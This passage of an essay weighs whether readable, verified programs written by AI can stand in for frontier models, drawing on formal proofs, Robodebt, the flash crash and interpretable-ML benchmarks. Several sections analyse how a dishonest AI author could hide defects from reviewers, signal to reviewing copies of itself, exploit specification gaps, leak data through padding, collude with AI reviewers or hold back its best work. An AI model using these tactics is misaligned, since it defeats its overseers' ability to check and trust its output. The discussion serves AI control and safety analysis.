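The delay may not last, because models are getting much faster at writing formal proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that by November Anthropic needed only 30 hours to repeat its work on Fermat's theorem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, took about 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify.

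Mathematics is also a favourable case because mathematicians had usually agreed on the statement of a problem long before any AI tried it, whereas someone has to write a new specification for almost every piece of software.

### Why a dishonest author is harder to catch

Where no proof exists, people and other models have to review the work, and even experts miss errors that nobody tried to hide. The start-up Axiom Math says it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers while formalising a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry, according to Quanta Magazine. AI developers also misjudge their own models' proofs. OpenAI was confident in one of its answers to First Proof, a set of research-level problems, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts later found the answer wrong.

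Several reviewers ought to do better than one. Suppose three reviewers each catch 90% of a careless author's defects, and what one reviewer misses has nothing to do with what the others miss. The chance that all three miss a given defect is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Out of 1,000 defects, one would get through.

Suppose instead that the reviewers have the same training and all overlook the same tenth of defects, such as those that involve rounding. Each still catches 90%, but together they miss 100 defects in 1,000 instead of one. An author who knows which defects they overlook can introduce only that kind, and the reviewers will miss them all. The average miss rate is therefore useful for judging the risk from a careless author, but not from a dishonest one, who needs only one kind of defect that the reviewers reliably miss.

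The same applies to tests. Random testing has little chance of finding a fault that depends on one rare input, and a dishonest author can choose an input nobody else would think of. The program could store only a scrambled version of that input, from which no one can work out the original, and scramble each incoming value the same way to check for a match. A careful reader would notice this strange comparison but couldn't tell which input would trigger the fault.

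The Underhanded C Contest asks entrants to write C programs that look clean, readable and correct but secretly misbehave in a specified way. In the best entries, the defect would pass for an innocent mistake even if someone found it. The contest is good evidence that reading a short program does not protect against a clever author. It is weaker evidence about how often deception would succeed, because people remember the winning entries and C has unusually many places to hide things. A frontier model might be better at this than the contestants, and it could also draw on published research about the mistakes reviewers make.

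Because deliberate defects can look exactly like accidents, reviewers who want to exclude all sabotage have to exclude all serious bugs. No procedure can do this for every possible program, since none can even decide whether every program will eventually stop. Organisations can make the job easier by restricting how authors write code. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which writes software for spacecraft, has rules for C that require each loop to have an upper limit on its repetitions that a checking tool can confirm, except for a marked main loop that waits for requests. The rules also forbid functions from calling themselves, directly or through other functions, and programs from claiming new memory after startup.

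Under these rules, tools can confirm that a program will finish each piece of work and won't run out of memory midway. The rules also forbid much of the clever code in which a dishonest author might hide something. But they can't guarantee that the program does the right thing. The emergency department's program needed no loops, yet it sent home patients with stiff necks because two of its own rules were in the wrong order. The JPL rules therefore work best alongside a specification and, where possible, a proof.

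### Whether the reviewers might collude

There are too few human reviewers, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, human review has already fallen behind AI-written code. AI reviewers could help, but if people can't trust the model that wrote a program, they may have no better reason to trust the models that review it. Several AI systems might even work together to approve a harmful program.

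Drexler thinks designers can prevent this. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he suggests giving systems rival roles, training them differently, and limiting how they communicate. A critic trained to find faults succeeds by exposing the generator's defects, and it gains nothing from cooperating with the generator.

The strongest part of this argument is that one honest reviewer may be enough to expose a defect. The reviewer can point to an input on which the program fails, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the program on that input, even if every other reviewer approved the program. A conspiracy to hide the defect therefore has to include every reviewer capable of finding it. If each of five such reviewers had an independent 10% chance of joining, the chance that all five joined would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

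The main objection is that the reviewers may not be independent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some learn from one another's outputs, so they could all have the same blind spot or unwanted tendency without communicating. Suppose there is a 2% chance that something in the shared data would lead all five reviewers to let a harmful program through. The chance of failure is then at least 2%, or 2,000 times the earlier estimate, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not bring it below 2%.

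The model that writes a program could use variable names or an odd layout to signal to another copy of itself that reviews the code. Engineers can interfere with such signals by using a simple tool to rename the variables and reformat the code before any model reviews it, although human readers would then lose helpful names.

Researchers can test AI reviewers by planting defects and counting how many they find, but this covers only the tricks that somebody thought of. Adding reviewers with different weaknesses, such as human experts, conventional analysis tools and older models, would probably help more. Older models may be less able to hide anything, but they may also fail to understand what a newer model has written. When a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the October results, it described the result as "a serious hallucination", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's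 latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The model may have found a real error or failed to follow a correct argument, and readers can't tell which from its answer alone.

### What a proof leaves open

A machine-checked proof removes most of these worries about the property it proves, but it can't show that this was the right property to prove. In the pharmacy example, suppose there is only enough of the ingredient for one batch of the first medicine, but somebody typed *x* ≤ 2 instead of *x* ≤ 1. The plan for two batches of each would still have a valid certificate, but the pharmacy couldn't carry it out. The best real plan would be one batch of the first medicine and three of the second, for a profit of 9.

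Specifications also leave things out. The one for adding lists of 0s and 1s sets no limit on the length of the result. These lists start with the ones place, so zeros at the end don't change the value, just as 007 is still 7. A program could add correctly, then attach a billion zeros to every answer and exhaust the computer's memory. It could also vary the number of extra zeros to pass hidden information about its inputs to another program. A proof that the program meets the specification would be valid in both cases.

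Such gaps are common enough to affect research. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the specifications they had translated between languages and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation, and others were already missing one in the original. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* excludes six of the benchmark's nine Lean collections because of their specifications. Mathematicians have the same trouble, and the Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, a library of conjectures written in Lean, invites contributors to correct statements that don't capture the intended problem.

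A dishonest model would benefit most from writing the specification, since it could leave exactly the gap it needed. People therefore need to write the specification, or at least study it more closely than the program. They can test it by checking whether it rules out programs they know to be bad. For some tasks, Bursuc and colleagues also run the finished program on tests withheld from the model, because a model with access to them could easily write a program to pass them.

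Engineers can sometimes use an existing program as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), a model receives a slow but trusted program *f* and has to write a faster one, *f*′, with a proof that

*f*′(*v*) = *f*(*v*)

for every valid input *v*. Nobody has to describe the right behaviour in logic, because the old program already defines it. The new program inherits any mistakes in the old one, however, and for a new kind of task there is no old program to copy.

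Another difficulty is that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, which may differ from the real world where harm happens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and others, sets out an approach with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in it, and a verifier that produces evidence that an AI system meets the specification. Critics argue that the world model would have to be extremely detailed and accurate for its guarantees to mean much.

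An insulin pump shows the problem. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is *g* and must not fall below 4. The model of the patient assumes that each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 2, so the program gives no more than

(*g* − 4)/2

units. If *g* is 8, the most it gives is two units, which leave the patient at 4 or above. The proof is easy and correct. But exercise can make the body more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowers the patient's blood sugar by 3 that afternoon, the same dose brings it down to 2, which is dangerous. A generator that had supplied the figure of 2 could have caused this without a single false step in its proof.

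Supporters of guaranteed safety reasonably reply that the model doesn't have to be exact if its assumptions are cautious. The pump's designers could assume a drop of up to 4 per unit and accept smaller doses. They could also monitor the patient and stop the pump when the readings don't match the model. These precautions work well when experts know the possible range of each important quantity, but much less well when the harm depends on millions of people's decisions, as in a bank run or an election, because nobody knows the worst case.

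The last gap is between the program that people read and the one that runs. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how it could secretly insert a backdoor. He altered a compiler to add a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. He then made it add both this alteration and the self-copying step whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After that he could delete both alterations from the source. Anyone who read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the altered one would still contain them.

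David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling. Suppose an organisation suspects compiler A but has its source code, and also has an unrelated compiler B. It compiles A's source twice:

A's source → compiled by B → A₁

A's source → compiled by A₁ → A₂

A₁ and the suspect compiler may differ in every byte because different compilers made them, but if both are faithful to A's source, they should behave identically and produce the same result when they compile that source. If A₂ matches the suspect compiler exactly, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless B contains a matching trick. The comparison works only if A always gives the same output for the same input, and someone still has to read A's source. A match would be much less reassuring if the same frontier model had written both compilers, because the check depends on B being unrelated to the suspect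 compiler.

### Rejecting a bad program and getting a good one

All of these checks can keep a bad artifact out of service, but they can't make the generator write a good one. For example, a program that refers every patient to a doctor would pass a check that it never wrongly sends anyone home, but it would be useless. If nothing the generator writes passes, people can't readily tell whether the task is impossible, the task is too hard for that model, or the model failed deliberately.

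A generator could also hold back its best work. The pharmacist would notice this because dual values prove that a plan is the best one, but Google's engineers have no such proof for their scheduling rule. They know how much capacity it recovers, but not whether the model could have found a rule that recovers more. People can ask several different models and keep the best solution, which helps unless all the models hold back.

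Refusal also loses its force if the generator can keep trying. Suppose a review lets a harmful program through once in 1,000 times, and the generator submits a new version after each rejection. The chance that at least one gets through in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. If the reviewers explain each rejection, the odds get worse, because the explanations tell the generator what they notice. A sound proof checker doesn't wear down like this, since no number of attempts will produce a valid proof of a false statement.

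Reviewers without a proof could limit the number of attempts, or stop using a generator once they find that it deliberately hid a defect. The second rule is hard to apply when the best-hidden defects look like accidental errors. A strict organisation would keep discarding models that had only made an error, while a lenient one would return the sabotaged program for repair and give the generator another attempt.

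## How a readable artifact can still cause large-scale harm

A reviewer who knows an artifact's rules can say what it will do at each step. To know its consequences, the reviewer must also work out where the steps lead and how they affect people, markets and other programs. The bounded-effects premise, that an artifact which passes its checks stays within known limits in use, is about these consequences, so knowing the rules is not enough to establish it.

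### Short rules that are hard to predict

Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by three and add one. Then repeat until the result is 1. Starting from 6, this gives

6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

A child can follow the Collatz rule: if a number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Repeating the rule takes 26 to 1 in ten steps, but 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Computers have confirmed that every starting number up to at least 2⁶⁸ reaches 1, but mathematicians have tried for more than 80 years to prove this for all numbers and have not succeeded. So people can understand every line of a program that repeats the rule until it reaches 1 and still not know whether the program stops for every starting number.

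Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs output that some programs have and others don't. It shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

The reason is fairly simple. Suppose somebody had a checker that could tell whether any given program would ever output the command "open the valve". Take any program *P* and build a new one that works like this:

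run *P* silently → output "open the valve"

The new program gives the command only if *P* finishes. The checker would therefore reveal whether *P* finishes, whatever *P* is, and Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that for all programs.

A hospital doesn't need a checker that can decide about every possible program, because it can reject any program the checker can't handle. Engineers can also restrict how they write code, as JPL does for spacecraft. If every loop has a fixed limit and every input has a fixed size, a computer could in principle try every possible run.

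For example, a Collatz program limited to 10,000 steps always stops. Finding out whether any 64-bit number reaches that limit could still mean testing 18 billion billion numbers, so the limit makes an impossible question answerable, but answering it may take a lot of computation. Google's scheduling rule and the emergency department's list have no loops. For artifacts like these, the larger danger is that people will install a harmful program even though they can predict exactly what it will do.

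### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the system dealt with this. It took annual earnings, *Y*, and calculated

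assumed fortnightly income = *Y*/26

If the result was higher than the income the person had declared for a fortnight, the system prompted the person to explain the difference. People who could not show that they had declared their income correctly received a demand for repayment.

The calculation is right for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight but wrong for people like Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme. In her account, quoted on the policy blog Austaxpolicy, she worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit, and the system spread her wages over the whole year.

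Some invented figures show how this creates a debt. Suppose a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then studies for 13 fortnights with no income and claims a benefit only while studying. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $400. The year's earnings are $26,000, so the system assumes an income of

$26,000/26 = $1,000

in every fortnight, including those with no income. For each fortnight of study, it calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × ($1,000 − $400) = $300. The total is

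13 × $300 = $3,900

although the person owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would be another $390.

Such cases were common. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, government data showed that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, and many people claimed benefits for only part of a year.

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts and approved A$475 million in compensation. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion, but The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme cost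 it more than A$2.4 billion.

### Why readability did not stop it

Robodebt's central rule, averaging, was simple enough for anyone who could divide to understand, and some people objected before the scheme began. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints an overview by Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal.

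The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined the system's business rules and reported in April 2017 that they accurately reflected the law. But he could not tell from the rules whether the law allowed averaging, and officials had given him a false account of the legal advice. Ministers then used his report to defend the scheme.

An artifact can be readable to the office that runs it but still opaque to the people it affects. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The Department of Human Services, which ran the system, corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. The people billed were in a worse position than the tribunal because their notices did not explain the calculation.

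Automation greatly increased the damage. Officials had averaged incomes before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year and could ask employers for details. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia concluded that the problem with averaging "should have been obvious" to the ministers and senior officials in charge. Robodebt is therefore much better evidence that finding an error achieves little if the people in charge want the savings and control what outsiders learn. It is poor evidence that reviewers can't find errors in readable rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended opening business rules and algorithms to independent experts and considering a body to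 audit automated decisions. Both would be easier to apply to a readable artifact than to a neural network, but someone has to require them.

### Programs that react to one another

Even if everyone involved is honest, reviewers of a single program may be unable to foresee how it will interact with other programs. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes before recovering, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated this "flash crash".

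Their conclusions appeared in CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises them, the crash began when a trader used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program's rule for each minute was

contracts to sell = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

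and it took no account of the price.

Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, though, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing many of the same contracts among themselves. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders resell contracts to one another until the volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyers have appeared.

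A careful reviewer could have rejected the rule because it ignored the price. But the size of the fall depended on how other firms' programs would respond, and those programs were trade secrets, so nobody could have read all the code involved, even if every firm could read its own. The selling program may not have been the only cause, since US authorities later charged a trader in London with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

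Two years later, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because of its own software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one. The new code reused a flag, a setting that turns a function on or off, and on the eighth server that flag still activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. An earlier change had also disconnected the old function from the counter that tracked when a customer's order was complete, so it kept trading. It made about four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

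Knight's engineers had the source code, but the version they had just written was not the one running on the eighth server. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too. A firm can prevent this mix-up by having a computer confirm that each server runs the version reviewers approved, and the same check works for the weights of a neural network.

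A company that replaced one frontier model with hundreds of small artifacts would have more of these connections to manage. Drexler recommends studying connected services both as designs that should be stable and as possible agents, because no clear line separates agents from other systems. Readable code makes it easier to study them as designs, at least where one organisation owns all the parts.

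### Designs that are dangerous because they work

Robodebt and the trading programs did harm because people made mistakes or ignored them. A design can also be dangerous because it does exactly what its user wants. Clear instructions for building a weapon are more dangerous than muddled ones, and the qualities that help a reviewer understand a design also help someone who wants to misuse it.

Readable programs are easy to copy and alter. To use a frontier model, a thief has to steal a very large set of weights and find the computers to run it, but a short program may fit in an email and run on a laptop. Anyone who can read the program can also find and delete the line that enforces a safety limit.

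A developer that keeps a black box on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses these controls over a program once other people have copies. Releasing a readable artifact with a dangerous capability could therefore be worse than offering controlled access to the model that wrote it. The developer could keep the artifact on its own servers too, but then the protection would come from secrecy and access controls, and publishing the code for outside review would remove it.

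Defenders can read a published design as well as attackers can, and Drexler expects advanced AI services to help with detection and defence. This helps most when defenders can act quickly, for example by fixing a software flaw before many attackers exploit it. It helps much less against a physical weapon with no good defence.

Readability makes it easier for a reviewer to recognise a dangerous design and withhold it, but by then the design exists and the reviewer has seen it. Developers would do better to screen requests before the generator writes anything. This screening works the same way whatever form the answer would take.

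Some harmful designs would pass such a screen because their owners have ordinary commercial aims. Drexler warns about services that please the people they harm, such as games that AI has made more addictive. A social network could rank posts by a one-line formula that predicts how long each will hold a user's attention. Publishing the formula would not make it any less effective at keeping users online late at night.

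### Which safeguards depend on readability

Supporters of artifacts can reply that nobody has to rely on reading alone. Engineers already limit what a program may do, simulate it, release it in stages, monitor it and keep a way to switch it off. A rough formula shows what these safeguards change:

total harm ≈ *h* × *r* × *T*

where *h* is the harm from one bad decision, *r* is the number of bad decisions per minute and *T* is the number of minutes before someone stops the system. For Knight Capital, *h* × *r* was about $10 million a minute, and *T* was 45. Robodebt was far slower, with unlawful debts for about 8,000 people in an average month, but it ran for 52 months.

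Narrow scope reduces *h* by limiting what each decision can do. A black box can have the same limits if other software enforces them, as Borg does for its scheduling rule. But a narrow task can still be harmful. Robodebt did little more than compare two numbers and send out letters, and it did so much damage because the government could take the money it claimed people owed.

Simulation also works for either kind of system. Officials could have tested Robodebt on old files in which compliance officers had established a person's true fortnightly income. The test would have revealed false debts whether the system used simple division or a neural network. Being able to read the formula makes it easier to choose test cases, because anyone who sees *Y*/26 can think of a student who worked for half the year. Simulating a market is harder because no trader has the other firms' programs.

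Staged release exposes a small group to faults first, and it also requires no understanding of the code. Robodebt went through pilots in 2015 and a limited release to about 1,000 people in 2016. Only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact, which should have warned officials that the system would average the incomes of many who had never seen its letters. The officials expanded the system without a proper evaluation. Staged release can also miss faults that appear only at full scale. The flash crash program, for example, might have sold 75 contracts without anyone noticing.

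Monitoring and shut-off reduce *T*, and may help most when events move too fast for people to think. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The safeguard responded only to market activity and used no information about its cause. An automatic limit on the total value of Knight's trades could have halted them in the same way.

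Readability helps more after people have noticed a problem. The delay *T* includes the time people take to notice a problem, find its cause and decide to act. A readable program can shorten the search for the cause, although Knight's engineers removed the wrong code from their servers during their search. Readability can't make people act on what they find. In December 2016, three months after Robodebt's full launch, Australia's main welfare organisation told the responsible minister that averaging was producing false debts. The department paused the system in January 2017, then restarted it after the Ombudsman's report, and the government did not abandon the method until November 2019.

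Readable rules can also make harm easier to remedy. The Australian government could offer refunds to everyone whose debt rested wholly or partly on averaging, because averaging was a distinct step in the calculation. The Federal Court of Australia notes that by the time the first settlement was agreed, the government had refunded A$707.9 million of the A$751 million it had collected. Identifying the debts still took a huge and costly programme. If a neural network had combined annual income with a hundred other facts, officials might have had to reconsider every case from the beginning.

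Another advantage of a readable system is that people can sometimes do its work themselves. Nurses could apply a short triage list by hand if the computer failed, so a hospital could switch the program off without closing its emergency department. They couldn't do the same with a neural network's weights. This makes a shut-off switch more useful, because managers hesitate to turn off something they can't replace.

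### Whether any of these cases approaches a catastrophe

None of the three cases was nearly as severe as the catastrophes the proposal is meant to prevent. Robodebt was the gravest because its harms included deaths, which refunds could not undo, but it did not threaten Australian society as a whole. Knight's loss fell mainly on the firm. The flash crash was over within the hour, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most absurd trades.

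Less reassuringly, the damage stayed limited for reasons that had little to do with the programs. Money can be returned and a market can reopen, but a program that controlled dams or weapons could do irreversible harm within minutes. Programs are also easy to copy, which adds to the danger because copies share their faults. If several countries run their power grids with the same program, an extreme solar storm could make it fail in all of them at once. Countries that all relied on one frontier model would have the same problem, so this is more a reason to use several different artifacts than to prefer frontier models.

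The clearest example of a single readable artifact that could cause a catastrophe is a design for a weapon of mass destruction. It could do so without a software fault or a connection to critical infrastructure, and switching off the AI that generated it would not remove the copies.

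## Tasks that may not fit into a readable artifact

Robodebt's central rule was a single division, and the selling program in the flash crash multiplied one number by 0.09. But many of the tasks people want frontier models to do, such as recognising a face or finding a fault in a million lines of code, may not fit into any program short enough to read. When a task doesn't fit, the coverage premise fails, and people have to use a black box or go without.

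### Most functions have no short program

The description length of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

Take all the functions that turn 20 yes/no inputs into a yes/no answer. The inputs have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a function has to give one of two answers to each. The number of different functions is therefore

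2^(2²⁰) = 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶

There are far fewer short programs. A program is a string of bits, and fewer than 2ᵏ strings are shorter than *k* bits. Programs shorter than a million bits can therefore compute fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of these functions, or fewer than one in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶. Almost every function needs a program of at least a million bits, nearly as long as a table that lists all 1,048,576 answers.

This limit applies to neural networks as much as to readable artifacts, because a network's weights, together with the code that runs them, are also a description of what it computes. A network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each takes up 160,000 bits, so networks of that size can't compute most of these functions either. No training method could learn them from examples, because the known answers don't help predict the rest.

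The tasks people care about have structure. Checking whether more than ten of the 20 answers are yes takes one line of code. In an example from *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), GPT-5 received 100 labelled numbers, each 100 digits long, and had to work out what the labels meant. It tried rules about the digits, then rules about remainders, and then arrived at the Miller–Rabin test, a standard fast check for whether a number is prime. The test takes a few dozen lines of code, whereas a table of answers for all numbers of that length would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The test was almost certainly in GPT-5's training data, so the example is better evidence that models can recognise a known short program than that they can invent a new one.

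If a network does well on inputs it was not trained on, its task must have some structure, and a program no longer than the network can do the task equally well. For a frontier model, though, that maximum length is tens of billions of bits or more. Nobody can simply calculate how much shorter the program for a given task could be, because no procedure can find the length of the shortest program for every function.

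A long artifact can also be easier to check than a short one. People can check a telephone directory with a million entries because no entry affects another, but they may be unable to check 2,000 interacting rules.

### Tables of noisy facts

Readable models do best on tabular data, which comes in rows and columns, like a bank's loan records. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her later paper, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), limits the claim to noisy problems, in which the same facts can lead to different outcomes. For example, one of two borrowers with identical records may repay while the other doesn't. The paper argues that on most noisy tabular problems, a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper performs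 about as well as a black box.

Her explanation starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a given kind that perform about as well as the best one. In symbols, it contains every model *f* for which

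error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + *θ*

where *θ* is a small loss of accuracy that people are willing to accept.

Noise tends to enlarge this set of good models. Suppose a bank tests two models on the same 1,000 loans, and they disagree about 100 of them. If neither model is really better, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and one model could easily finish ten loans ahead by chance. The bank therefore can't tell from a lead of one percentage point which model to prefer. Complex models also tend to fit the noise in the data, so simpler ones often perform better. Since simple functions can closely approximate many complex ones, a large set of good models probably includes some that people can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes this argument in more detail.

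Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Power engineers could understand that formula, and their comments helped her team fix problems in the data.

However, D'Amour (2021) points out in *Revisiting Rashomon* that models with the same test accuracy can use the data in substantially different ways. They may therefore behave differently when conditions change. This is a reason to choose a readable one, since a doctor might notice a rule such as "asthma lowers the risk" before the hospital relies on it.

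Language models can now write models of this sort. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026), a language model wrote a set of rules one at a time. After each rule, an ordinary program gave more weight to the cases that the rules so far got wrong, then gave the language model a new sample. The finished classifier adds up the weights of the rules that apply to a case, without using the language model. A typical set had about 4 to 14 rules. When the prompts included some summary statistics, these sets beat the strongest conventional rule learner at eight of nine sizes of training data.

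Part of the advantage came from the language models' general knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced names such as "age" and "income" with meaningless labels, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Six models, including a small open one, finished within 1.5 percentage points of each other. For tables like these, developers may not need a frontier model as the generator, which would remove much of the risk from the design stage. The similar results also suggest that a more capable generator would not make the rules much more accurate.

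Kumar and colleagues compared their rules with other readable models, not with the best black boxes, and those have improved quickly. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has learned from a great many tables in advance. It takes in a new table of past cases and predicts further rows from it. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess, according to how often they beat one another. Boosted trees, which add up the results of many decision trees, were near the top of its first ranking. In the ranking that *TabAbax* (2026) reports, covering 51 datasets, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular scores 1,957, while CatBoost, a leading version of boosted trees, scores 1,169 even after tuning. By the Elo formula, Kumo-Tabular's chance of winning on a given dataset is

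1/(1 + 10^(−788/400)) ≈ 0.99

*Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports another foundation model, LimiX-2-1016, slightly further ahead.

Elo scores count every win equally, whatever its margin. *TabTune* (2025) puts the usual advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar gap on 49 datasets, with average scores of 0.854 for foundation models and 0.828 for boosted trees. Both papers tested foundation models older than the current leaders, so the gap has probably grown.

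Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems. That now looks too strong as a general claim about tabular data, although an average over 51 datasets can hide many cases like the manholes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a recent comparison as strong evidence that readable models need not be less accurate. But if readable models only match boosted trees, which are themselves hard to read, they now trail the newest black boxes by at least a few points. For a bank that decides 100,000 loans a year, a three-point gap would mean 3,000 more mistakes.

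### Pictures, chess and text

Rudin does not make this claim about pictures and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the right answer does not depend on chance, and a more detailed model can keep getting better.

The prototype that Segerie and Gédéon built for *Constructability* shows how much accuracy a simpler structure can lose. It was meant to recognise one kind of flower. Claude helped draw up a chart of how visible features combine into objects, and small neural networks learned to detect individual features. Together, a network for petals and one for the central disk recognised flower heads with 85% accuracy. In a test where half the pictures showed the flower, the full system classified 76% correctly. (A reader's comment quotes 79%, apparently from an earlier version of the post.) A single small network trained on the whole task reached 92%, so the modular system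 made three times as many errors. This was an early experiment by two people, and today's models might well design better parts.

Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, tried a larger version with no neural networks in the finished system. A language model wrote up to 1,000 functions that each calculated one number from the input. To tell an 8 from a 5, for example, one function counted the loose ends in the handwritten digit, because an 8 is made entirely of loops. The researchers then trained 500 decision trees on these numbers.

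| Task | Modular or written program | Opaque system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising one kind of flower | 76% | 92% | Segerie and Gédéon |
| Reading handwritten digits | 96.9% | 98.8% | Poesia and Sampaio |
| Sorting pictures of clothing | 88.5% | 90.9% | Poesia and Sampaio |
| Detecting AI-written text (F1, which counts misses and false alarms) | 98.8 | 99.0 | Poesia and Sampaio |
| Choosing the same chess move as a top program | 33.5% | 58.5% | Poesia and Sampaio |

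The digits and clothing are easy tests. Decision trees that used the raw pixels scored 95.6% and 88.3%, so the written functions added little. Chess is more informative. With 50 million training positions, the neural network matched the top program's move only 30.3% of the time, less often than the written functions did after 200,000. With 500 million it reached 58.5%, while the written functions gained almost nothing from more data. Poesia and Sampaio think one reason is that their functions can't build on each other, as the layers of a deep network do. If this pattern holds more widely, readable programs will compete best with neural networks when data is scarce, and will fall behind as it becomes plentiful.

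These programs are also readable only in a loose sense. A chess model can contain 50,000 lines of code, which would take a team at least several weeks to inspect. Reading selected parts was still useful, because it showed that the text detector relies heavily on how writers mix curly and straight quotation marks. Someone cheating could probably fool it by changing a setting.

Very short programs are enough for some text tasks. When METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face breach, it had to sort many messages between the agents involved. According to Kumar and colleagues, its researchers worked with AI agents to design simple search patterns to do this. The AI agents could have classified the messages directly, but METR had noticed that they described other agents' reasoning and deception too charitably. A search pattern misses a lot of meaning, but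 it applies the same test to every message.

### Skalse's dilemma

Skalse has an answer for people who doubt that readable programs can do difficult jobs. His example is running a company, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a neural network can do the job.
2. Anyone who fully understood the network could write down how it does the job, as a program that people can read.
3. Suppose no readable program can do the job.
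4. Then nobody can fully understand the network.

Doubters therefore can't rely on interpretability research instead, at least if they want it to explain the whole network. One reader added that explaining a network means finding a readable version of that particular network, whereas Skalse would accept any readable program that performs the task, so his goal can't be harder to achieve.

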